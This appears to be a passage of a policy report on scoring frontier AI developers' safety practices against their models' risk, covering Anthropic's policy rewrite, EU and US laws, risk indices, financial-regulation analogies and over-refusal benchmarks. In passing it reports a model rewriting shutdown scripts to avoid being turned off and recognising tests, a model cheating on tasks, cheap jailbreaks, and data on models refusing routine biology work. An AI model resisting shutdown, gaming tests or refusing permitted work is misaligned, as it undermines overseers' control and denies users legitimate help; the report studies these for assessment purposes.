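Other commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, even if that requires a delay. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

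None of these commitments covers a close race in which one rival is careless, the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for rewriting the policy. In such a race, Anthropic could still pause but hasn't promised to.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Anthropic had another reason for the rewrite, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, summarise. The argument goes like this:

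1. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.
2. Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed.
3. Therefore, Anthropic had an incentive to decide that it hadn't, which could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

The company's record makes this plausible. One of its old thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but that ruling this out was getting harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. To its credit, Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway. In Version 3, Anthropic then dropped the entry-level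 threshold and kept only a higher one.

The higher threshold concerns how fast AI is improving. A company can cross it by building a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if the pace of progress doubles, probably because of AI's own contribution, and seems likely to increase further. Doubling means that two years of normal progress happen in one. In Anthropic's illustration, better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 each year, so at double speed they would multiply it by 81 in a year.

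In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to the private version. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In the illustration, a factor of 1.97 would multiply effective scale by about 76 instead of 81.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought they had. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and saw only the public evidence.

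On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It made the declaration in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model.

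The declaration is some evidence for the incentive argument. Once crossing the threshold no longer implied a pause, Anthropic declared that it had been crossed, before its current models had clearly crossed it. But AI had also become much better at research by then, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to warn investors about risks, so it's hard to know how much the new policy contributed to the declaration.

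The declaration also brings less demanding duties than it once might have. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, logs of all its critical AI development work, and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. It had already met one of the attached goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, it had a system for finding jailbreaks that it judged at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined.

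Anthropic's recommendations to the industry at this threshold go much further. They include making a strong argument that nobody with inside access, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. In November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having crossed the threshold.

Critics reply that Anthropic abandoned a commitment just as it was about to matter. Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because admitting a high risk in a report and defending the release anyway will cause less of an outcry than breaking a promise would have. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything like the risk reports.

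Even so, Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. The old promise allowed an exception if rivals took fewer precautions, and they had never thought a pause likely. They prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. Such a statement does seem more informative, but the public has lost a commitment that would have embarrassed Anthropic if it had gone ahead without pausing.

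Scorecards could easily recreate the same incentive. If an assessor demands more of a company only once the company declares that a threshold has been crossed, staying silent becomes the easiest way to keep a good grade. The assessor therefore has to judge for itself whether the threshold has been crossed, and treat the company's declaration as one piece of evidence.

### Developers below the frontier

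Most of these safeguards would be premature for developers below the frontier. METR's template for such developers, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, lets them put off the heavier duties as long as they meet certain conditions.

This is a good model for the bottom of a requirement table because a small developer knows in advance what would end its lighter treatment. It also rightly requires the developer to keep showing that it still qualifies. The arrangement works badly if the developer checks too rarely. A company that builds on somebody else's open-weight model should check the conditions before each release, because a single release could take its systems from harmless to dangerous.

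### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, warned that the compute threshold will capture too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass it with models well behind the best. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can extend the duties to a model below the threshold.

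Once a model is in the group, the code adjusts what the developer has to do. Its recital on proportionality ties the depth of assessment and the amount of documentation to the size of the risk. Under its recital on precaution, developers should take into account where research and adoption are heading when the science doesn't yet allow a full assessment of a risk.

These principles are compatible. A developer can do less where it has shown that the risk is low, but can't treat missing evidence as proof of low risk.

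The rule on state-of-the-art measures works the same way. Companies that sign the code accept that they will often need measures at least as good as the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with less advanced measures. So the developer of a weak model can use simpler methods if they are enough to show it is weak.

Requirements tied to the state of the art rise when somebody invents a better safeguard, but the state of the art may not be good enough. SaferAI's hypothetical company, which matched the best existing framework on every criterion, scored only 54%.

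A developer also faces lighter requirements if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed, or that was on the market before the code came out and gives no reason for concern. The new model must not create new ways of causing harm, must score no higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities, and must have no known differences that would raise the risk. The developer must also know enough about the reference model, including its safeguards, which is easy if the model is one of its own but hard if it is a rival's closed model. A small company making its first large model might have nothing suitable to compare it with.

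Small and medium-sized firms get separate relief, including simpler ways to comply and possible exemptions from some reporting. Reducing their paperwork is sensible, but a startup with a very capable model could claim this relief as easily as one with a harmless model.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, defined by their compute and revenue, to write a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and protect unreleased model weights. They also have to send the state regular summaries of the risk from using their models internally. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so the company's framework determines when safeguards increase in response to risk.

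New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have limited risk directly by banning the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits.

| Rule | What triggers it | Basis |
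|---|---|---|
| EU: duties for models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations in training | Size |
| EU: the Commission adds a model below the threshold | Mainly its abilities and reach | Mostly risk |
| EU: relief for "similarly safe or safer" models | Comparison with a safe model | Risk |
| EU: relief for small firms | The size of the company | Size |
| California: a safety report with each new frontier model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Size |
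| California and New York: a published framework | Compute, plus revenue above $500 million | Size |
| California and New York: incident reports | A serious safety incident | Risk, after the fact |
| Illinois: an annual audit | Being a large frontier developer | Size |

Lawmakers have good reasons to rely on size. A company knows its revenue and roughly how much computing power it used, and a court can check both. Nobody can measure a model's danger that precisely, so a law based on danger would lead to disputes over every model. Size also indicates which companies can afford the paperwork. Assessors can best use compute to decide which companies to examine first, because it is a poor guide to which safeguards a particular model needs.

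Legal duties can also affect what companies write. Under SB 53, a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less in that framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework describes how its practices align with requirements in California and Europe, while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. An assessor should read both kinds of document and note which promises a regulator could enforce.

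### Vague, high and movable thresholds

Checking each company against its own thresholds would save an assessor a lot of work but make the results hard to compare, because companies set their thresholds in different places and it is hard to tell where some of them lie. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, calls the company's "High" threshold for cyber ability "pretty vague". That threshold refers to automating attacks, but AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. The commentary also finds it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's misuse safeguards would have to provide.

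More precise wording helps but does not prevent all disagreement. Anthropic's automated-research threshold has a numerical definition and a worked example, but well-informed people still disagreed about whether the company had crossed it.

A threshold can also be too high. OpenAI designed its framework around "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage would be at 50 times California's threshold but still below OpenAI's. OpenAI has other protections for lesser harms, but an assessor who used its thresholds would accept its view of which disasters deserve the strongest safeguards.

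The most serious problem is that a company can move a threshold when a model gets close to it. In the clearest case, xAI's Grok 4 exceeded the cyber limits in the company's February 2025 draft framework, and xAI left those limits out of the final version that August.

The final version contained some numbers, but they mostly described how the finished product should behave. For example, xAI aimed for its models to lie less than half the time on MASK, the test of lying under pressure. That target doesn't limit how dangerous the underlying model may be. An assessor still using the February draft would have asked which safeguards xAI added when Grok 4 passed the draft's limit.

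Dropping a draft is different from breaking a promise, and companies sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold. Anthropic had treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 it made them a trigger for more testing instead, because it had concluded that abilities at that level didn't require the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers changes to two more thresholds, for automated research and new biological weapons. One change settles a case that the earlier wording left unclear. Suppose progress would have halved without AI's help, but AI doubles it, so the overall pace stays the same. Under the July 2026 wording, the threshold isn't crossed, because the trend gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration. That position is reasonable, but it means AI could account for half of progress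 without crossing the threshold.

It would help an assessor judging a change to know how close the company's best model was to the old threshold, whether the company published a reason, and whether the change removed a safeguard requirement that was about to take effect. Anthropic's 2024 change looks fairly good on these tests. Its removal of the entry-level research threshold looks worse, because the company had just found it hard to say that Opus 4.6 was below that threshold. xAI's change looks worst, because its model had already exceeded the limit.

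### What an independent table would need

An assessor's own table should apply the same row to every company whose models have the same estimated ability, exposure and access. Each row should name the attackers or accidents the developer must guard against and the result its safeguards must achieve. Requiring a result is better than requiring a particular safeguard, because a developer with a bad classifier would get full marks for "install a classifier", and that requirement would be out of date once somebody found a better method. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer listing specific controls for future models, a practice it found "overly rigid".

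But a stated result is useful only if somebody can test it. If a table asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, it also needs to specify what would count as one. A rough version, based largely on Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and OpenAI's work on Astra, might look like this:

| Estimated ability | What the safeguards must achieve | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly weaker than a model found safe without safeguards | No special result | The comparison, repeated before each release |
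| Helps novices make known biological weapons | Individuals and small teams can't reliably get this help or steal the weights | Attacks on the filters by outside experts, with a set budget of time and money; a break-in test |
| Replaces scarce weapons experts | Well-funded teams can't get this help or steal the weights | The same tests with far larger budgets, and an outside review of security against states |
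| Attacks well-protected systems without human help | Users can't direct such attacks, and the model can't start one during training or testing | Success rates against all the layers together; attempts to break out of the training environment |
| Greatly speeds up AI research | Neither insiders nor the models themselves can secretly alter new models or the safety evidence | Complete logs, and reviewers with access to unredacted reports |

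The budgets distinguish these rows from a company's promise. If experts with $50,000 and a month can't find a reliable way around the filters, the developer passes the novice row. The expert row might require the filters to withstand experts with $5 million and a year. These figures are illustrations, and an assessor would need advice from people who plan such attacks professionally. Publishing these figures would still be an improvement, because a company that disagreed would have to argue about the numbers instead of whether its safeguards were "robust".

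Open-weight developers can't meet most of the requirements below the top row, because they have no control over downloaded copies. In effect, the table limits what they can publish. They could still train a more capable model and offer it only through their own service, under the same requirements as a closed developer.

The table also needs to account for evidence that a company won't release. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An assessor should insist on the right to publish such a list, so that readers know when a pass depends on evidence they can't see.

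Assessors will have to revise the table too, and they could move a threshold for bad reasons as easily as a company could. A company that is about to fail the assessment will lobby for a change, and some of its arguments may be correct. The simplest protection is to keep every old version public and, for one edition after each change, grade every company under both the old and new tables. Readers could then see which companies had improved their safeguards and which had benefited from a new rule.

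## Combining risk and practice into a score

With a risk estimate and a table of requirements, an assessor can list the requirements that each developer fails to meet. Many readers will want a single grade instead. To produce one, the assessor has to combine how dangerous a developer's systems are with how well the developer guards against that danger. AI researchers, rating agencies and bank regulators have all built scores like this, and the method of combining the two can change who passes.

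### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a public platform that monitors leading developers' models. The platform initially covered four dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each, a model gets a capability score and a safety score, which Concordia AI combines into a Risk Index.

A simplified formula for this kind of index, with both scores out of 100, is:

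risk = capability × (1 − safety ÷ 100)

The part in brackets is roughly the share of dangerous behaviour that the safeguards fail to stop. Here are the results for four invented models:

| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 8 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 16 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 15 |

Model B is half as capable as model A but gets twice the risk score, because its safeguards let through four times as much misuse. This result depends on the assumption that harm is proportional to the capability score. If model A could help start a pandemic and model B could only repeat a textbook, one successful misuse of A might be thousands of times worse than one of B, and A would be the riskier model despite its better safeguards.

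Concordia AI also plots capability against safety on a chart and marks a "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Of the invented models, only A and C are on the frontier, because C is more capable and less safe than both B and D. The most capable model is always on the frontier, however good its safeguards are, so A is there despite having the lowest risk score of the four. The chart helps assessors spot models that combine high capability with poor safety, but they shouldn't treat a place on the frontier as a failing grade.

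The platform's first results covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest index on record had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, made up most of the frontier. They were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

The report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In August the newsletter announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July, so part of the jump may come from changes in how it measures risk.

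### The AI-45° Law

A simpler way to combine the two scores is to ask whether safety is keeping up with capability. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) applied this idea in its "AI-45° Law", a way to balance the two. On a chart with capability on one axis and safety on the other, a developer that improved both at the same rate would move along a 45-degree line. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used the law as a guide for its risk zones.

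Despite its name, the law is a goal for developers rather than a finding about how AI develops. The paper also describes five levels of trustworthiness, from reliable perception up to reliable collaboration, and leaves testing the framework to future work.

A standard that expects more safety from more capable models is risk-relative in principle, but when it is used as a scoring rule, the results depend on the scale of the capability test. If testers switched to a harder test and every model's capability score halved, many models that had fallen short of the standard would now meet it without having become any safer.

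Models on the line can also pose different amounts of risk. Under the simplified formula, the risk is 16 for a model that scores 20 for both capability and safety, 25 for one that scores 50 for both, and 16 again for one that scores 80 for both. A developer could therefore follow the law exactly while its models become more dangerous for years.

### A weaker model with weaker safeguards

A safety score can also change a lot depending on how hard testers attack the model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) reported results with and without added guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but it agreed to the fee in advance and could not veto the findings.

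The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested (the original four plus harmful manipulation). But when testers adapted their jailbreaks to it, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI concluded that lower dangerous capabilities don't necessarily mean lower risk in deployment.

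Under the simplified formula, a less capable model can be riskier than a more capable one if attacks reduce its safety more. Suppose one model scores 60 for capability and 90 for safety in ordinary use, giving it a risk of 6. A second model scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety, giving it a risk of 8. Under attack, the first model's safety falls to 40 and the second's to 85. Their risks rise to 36 and 12, so the first model is now three times as risky as the second.

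DeepSeek can put guardrails on the service it runs, but people who download the model can leave them off. An assessor should therefore use the results without guardrails for the open weights and the results with guardrails for DeepSeek's own service.

In loss-of-control tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. It often identified such tests as tests, so neither figure reliably estimates what it would do in real use.

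### Exposure and management in ESG ratings

For years, investors have used scores that combine risk and practice. ESG ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Two of the largest rating agencies, MSCI and Sustainalytics, compare each company's exposure to a risk with how well it manages that risk. For example, a mine in a dry region is far more exposed to water shortages than a software company is.

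MSCI scores a company's exposure to risk and its management of that risk from 0 to 10, then roughly subtracts exposure from management. A company with one more point of exposure therefore needs one more point of management to get the same result. MSCI then compares the company with others in its industry before giving it a letter from AAA to CCC, so an oil producer can get a better letter than a software company with a higher score. If an AI scorecard copied this comparison, the best frontier developer could get top marks even if no frontier developer had adequate safeguards.

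Sustainalytics doesn't adjust for industry in this way. It estimates how much risk a company leaves unmanaged, including risk that no company could manage. Suppose a company has 50 points of exposure, of which 40 are manageable, and it manages half of those. That leaves 20 manageable points and 10 unmanageable ones, for a total of 30, the start of Sustainalytics' "high" category.

The unmanageable part of the risk is a good way to represent open weights. If publishing a model's weights made 30 of the 50 points of risk unmanageable, a developer that managed half of the remaining 20 would score 40. Its safety practices would look as good as before, but more of the risk would be outside its control.

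The analogy with ESG ratings has two main weaknesses. ESG ratings mostly estimate the risk to a company's investors, whereas an AI safety score should estimate the risk to everyone. Exposure is also easier to observe in most industries than in AI. Analysts can find out where a mine is and how much water it uses, but an AI developer controls much of the evidence about what its models can do.

### The bank examiners' matrix

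The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which coordinates US bank regulators, published its Cybersecurity Assessment Tool in 2015. A bank used it to rate its inherent risk on five levels, based on factors such as its internet connections, its online services and the attacks it faced. The bank then rated the maturity of its practices in five areas, from "baseline" to "innovative". A matrix showed which maturity levels suited each level of risk.

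An AI scorecard could copy several features of this tool. The baseline level consisted of minimum expectations from laws and official guidance, so even the least risky bank had requirements to meet. The matrix gave a range of suitable levels, which suits a rough risk estimate better than a precise target does. The tool also kept the five areas separate, and a bank reached a level in an area only by meeting every requirement for that level and the levels below it. Excellent staff training therefore couldn't make up for having no plan for responding to attacks.

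But banks filled in the tool themselves, and they could count many of the things that determined their risk. A developer can't count its model's dangerous abilities this way, and may not discover some of them until after release. A bank could also shut down a service it found too risky, while a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

The regulators retired the tool in August 2025, ten years after publishing it, and pointed banks to newer guidance. An AI version would need revising far more often.

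### Basel's two minimums

Banks hold capital, which is mostly the owners' money, to absorb losses before depositors lose anything. The international standards known as Basel III require more capital for riskier assets. Regulators set risk weights that reduce the amounts counted for safer assets and increase them for some riskier ones. Leaving aside extra buffers, a bank's core capital must be at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets. It must also be at least 3% of the bank's total exposure, which is not risk-weighted.

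Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and no other exposures. If the average risk weight is 20%, the risk-weighted rule requires 6% of $20 billion, or $1.2 billion. The unweighted rule requires $3 billion, which is more, so the bank needs $3 billion. If the average weight is 80%, the risk-weighted rule requires $4.8 billion, which exceeds the unweighted minimum, so the bank needs $4.8 billion.

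Regulators added the unweighted rule after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that looked well capitalised by risk-weighted measures turned out to have borrowed far too much. The rule limits the damage if the weights understate how risky a bank's assets are. Bank regulators have long records of unpaid loans to draw on. AI assessors have much worse data, so they have even more reason to set a minimum that doesn't depend on the risk estimate.

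A minimum can also be too high. The first bank could raise its average risk weight from 20% to 50% without needing more capital, because the unweighted rule would still require $3 billion. Similarly, if an AI scorecard's minimum exceeded most companies' risk-based requirements, those companies could build more dangerous models without having to improve their safeguards.

The analogy with bank capital fails because capital can absorb a loss from any source. A dollar set aside for bad mortgages can pay for a failed business loan, but a good whistleblowing policy can't make up for a filter that doesn't work. Adding up a developer's safeguards therefore makes much less sense than adding up a bank's capital.

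### Shortfall and ratio

Suppose an assessor has put practice and requirement on the same scale. The two simplest ways to compare them are:

shortfall = requirement − practice (or zero, if practice is higher)

ratio = practice ÷ requirement

These can rank the same two companies in opposite orders. The example below uses real scores from the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, but the requirements are invented and aren't estimates of either company's risk.

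| | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Practice (real) | 2.66 | 0.33 |
| Requirement (invented) | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Shortfall | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Ratio | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Mistral does better than Anthropic on shortfall because it has less left to do. It does worse on the ratio because it has done only a third of what its risk requires, while Anthropic has done almost three-quarters.

Mistral publishes its model weights, which could justify a higher requirement. Mistral would do worse than the other company on both measures if its requirement rose above 1.37, and better on both only if it were below about 0.46. Between those figures, which company does better depends on the formula, and few readers would notice that the assessor had chosen one.

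The ratio is very sensitive to changes in the requirement when the requirement is low. Raising Mistral's requirement from 0.4 to 0.8 would halve its ratio from 0.83 to 0.41. The shortfall is steadier but assumes every grade point is equal. A company might move from an F to a D by publishing a policy and running some basic tests, while moving from a B to an A could take years of security work.

Neither the ratio nor the shortfall measures expected harm. Two developers that each prevent half of the harm they should will both have a ratio of 0.5, even if the remaining harm is a few stolen passwords for one and a small chance of a pandemic for the other. The shortfall is more useful for seeing what a developer still has to do, but readers also need to see the risk itself.

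Another problem with using the Index's scores this way is that each is an average over six domains, which include information sharing and current harms but not the security of model weights. Even a score of 3.7 wouldn't establish that a company could keep a dangerous model from being stolen. A better design would compare each safeguard with its own requirement before combining the results.

### When one weak safeguard undoes the rest

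The Index's overall scores are averages, which can hide large differences among a company's domain grades. The Future of Life Institute publishes both, so readers can also compare companies by their worst domain.

| Company | Average | Lowest domain grade | Domains with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | 0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | 1 |
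| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | 2 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 5 |

Z.ai got Fs in risk assessment, existential safety and governance. Its average is still slightly higher than that of Alibaba, which got only two Fs. Z.ai's best grade was a C- for current harms, but good behaviour in ordinary conversations doesn't reduce the danger of skipping risk assessment.

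Scoring each company by its lowest domain grade gives Meta and Mistral the same score, though Meta failed one domain and Mistral failed five. A company with several Fs could also fix one of them without raising its score.

Whether to use an average or a minimum depends on how the safeguards work together. Suppose an attacker has four ways to get dangerous help from a model, and the developer's defences score as follows out of 100:

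| Route | Score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking the model | 95 |
| Bribing an employee | 90 |
| Using someone else's account | 95 |
| Stealing the weights | 20 |

The mean is 75, but the minimum, the security score, is 20, and an attacker who can choose any route will steal the weights. Raising the jailbreak score to 100 would increase the mean slightly but wouldn't stop that attacker. Raising the security score to 60 instead would triple the minimum.

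When several safeguards protect the same route, an attacker has to get past all of them. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and account checks independently stop half of the rest, together they stop 95%, which is more than the mean (70%) or the minimum (50%) of their individual rates. An assessor should therefore work out the combined strength of the safeguards on each route before looking for the weakest route.

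The weakest route depends on what the attacker can afford, so the assessor needs a separate minimum for each kind of attacker. A gap that only a hostile government could exploit doesn't make a model easy for a lone criminal to misuse. Attack costs are a convenient way to compare routes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that less than $300 was enough for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. If a developer's filters can be bypassed for $300, spending millions on a more secure building for its weights will do little to stop criminals.

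FAR.AI extends the argument to the whole industry, saying that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. Attackers can switch to the least protected company, which is a good reason to set a common minimum. But the weakest safeguards matter most when the model is capable enough to be useful to attackers, and a company's grade shouldn't fall because a rival is careless.

Averages cause a similar problem in scores for individual models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, publishes a different "Risk Index" covering six tests for high-risk behaviour. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the dashboard ranks models by their average score. This makes models easy to compare, but a model that does very badly on one test can still rank well.

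The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, publishes a separate result for each hazard and marks whether a model's weights are open or closed. A single jailbreak attempt on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of succeeding for chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance for biological weapons. The model also cheated in 8.0% of ordinary tasks. The average of these three figures, 6.6%, doesn't describe anything the model does.

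### A design that assessors could use

A workable score would start with a minimum standard that every developer has to meet, however much risk its systems pose. The standard should consist of the practices that can't be put off, such as capability tests and honest reporting, plus basic account security. METR's template for developers behind the frontier has a similar set of low-cost measures.

The floor should be pass or fail. If it earned points instead, a developer could skip testing and make up the points elsewhere. Mistral would currently fail because it hasn't published tests, but it could pass with little effort by making a convincing comparison with a safe model.

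FAR.AI has proposed a more demanding minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, built entirely from defences that developers already use. Companies can't easily claim that it is impossible to meet, but these defences may not be enough for the most capable models. The standard seems better suited to models that are worth an attacker's time than to every model.

Above the floor, requirements would rise with the estimated risk. The assessor would compare each safeguard, or each attack route, with its own requirement and give no extra credit for exceeding it. Without this cap, a developer could offset weak security with far more transparency than it needs. Whether a developer should lose marks for exceeding a requirement is a separate question.

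Because the risk estimate is uncertain, each requirement should be a range. Suppose the invented requirements were 3.3 to 4.0 for Anthropic and 0.4 to 2.0 for Mistral. Anthropic's shortfall would be between 0.64 and 1.34, and Mistral's between 0.07 and 1.67. Mistral's range contains all of Anthropic's, so the assessor shouldn't rank the two companies. If good tests narrowed Mistral's requirement to between 0.4 and 0.6, its shortfall would be at most 0.27, which is well below Anthropic's minimum of 0.64.

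A developer that meets the top of the range passes, and one that misses the bottom fails. A developer in between should be scored "undecided", unless the range is wide because the developer withheld evidence or never ran the tests. In that case, the assessor should use the top of the range.

The assessor should publish risk, practice and shortfall separately. A report on an invented developer might look like this:

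| Part of the report | Result |
|---|---|
| Floor | Passed |
| Risk | The model helps novices make known biological weapons, and might replace scarce experts |
| Practice: filters | Outside experts with $50,000 and a month found no reliable way around them |
| Practice: weight security | Outside testers copied the weights with the same budget |
| Shortfall: filters | None for novices; undecided for well-funded teams |
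| Shortfall: weight security | Fails even the lower requirement |

A reader who disagreed with the risk estimate could change it and keep the rest of the report. A customer could see that the filters worked, and an employee could see that management needed to spend more on security. If a journalist wanted a one-line result, the assessor could offer "fails on weight security", which would be harder to misread than a C+.

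## What excess precaution costs in practice

A score that gives no credit for exceeding the requirement gives developers little reason to exceed it, but doesn't penalize them for doing so. The case for adding a penalty depends on how much unnecessary safeguards burden other people, such as a biologist who can't get a routine question answered. Researchers have measured some of these burdens well. It is much harder to show that the risk didn't require a safeguard, because that takes evidence that the model was too weak to do the harm or that a less burdensome safeguard would have prevented it just as well.

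### Biologists and refused requests

Excess precaution most often leads a model to refuse a harmless request or hand it to a weaker model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests come in sets of three that differ mainly in their target. In one set, the model has to design one protein that binds to a human protein, another that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a third that binds to a toxin from staphylococcus bacteria. Each model received every request five times. Some models refused fewer than 1% of the requests, and one refused about 95%.

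A model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how well it tells risky requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues took the share of the riskiest requests that a model refused and subtracted the share of harmless ones it refused, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79 out of 1, though six models refused more requests overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions because it refused more harmless requests without refusing more of the riskiest ones.

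Opus 4.7's additional refusals look excessive, and a further test seems to support that. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 openly harmful requests that any well-behaved model should refuse. Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.7 refused them every time, so Opus 4.7's additional refusals brought no safety benefit on this test. But a real attacker would disguise the request. Claude Fable 5's safeguards withstood FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, while Grok 4.5's did not. These are newer models, but the contrast suggests that some of Anthropic's false refusals may be a side effect of resisting disguised requests.

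A low refusal rate can also mean that a model has hardly any safeguards. DeepSeek V3.2 refused under 1% of the main requests, but it also refused only once in 75 attempts at the openly harmful ones. Mistral Large 3 did no better on the harmful requests.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested disguised requests directly. A team of 14 experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 tasks that hide a hazard in the attached data. One routine task asks for small proteins that bind to cobra toxin, a step towards an antivenom. One hazardous task asks how to produce "the protein in the FASTA file", and only someone who examines the file will discover that the protein is a toxin.

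Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hidden hazards. Most refusals came from a filter that the provider runs separately from the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to words such as "pathogen" in the request, and so miss a danger in the attached file.

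Refusals hurt the biologists who do this work, especially if a refusal halfway through an automated task makes the whole task fail. But the study shows more clearly that the precautions are poorly targeted than that they are excessive. The combinations that refused more routine tasks also caught more of the hidden hazards, with a correlation of 0.91, so loosening a filter would probably let more hazards through. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, and a cautious developer could reasonably refuse some of them.

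Refusals might target hazards more accurately if the model could examine the data before anything blocks the request. When the testers asked models to judge the tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% before. The gain is small and comes from few runs, because the filters still blocked many requests before the models could judge them.

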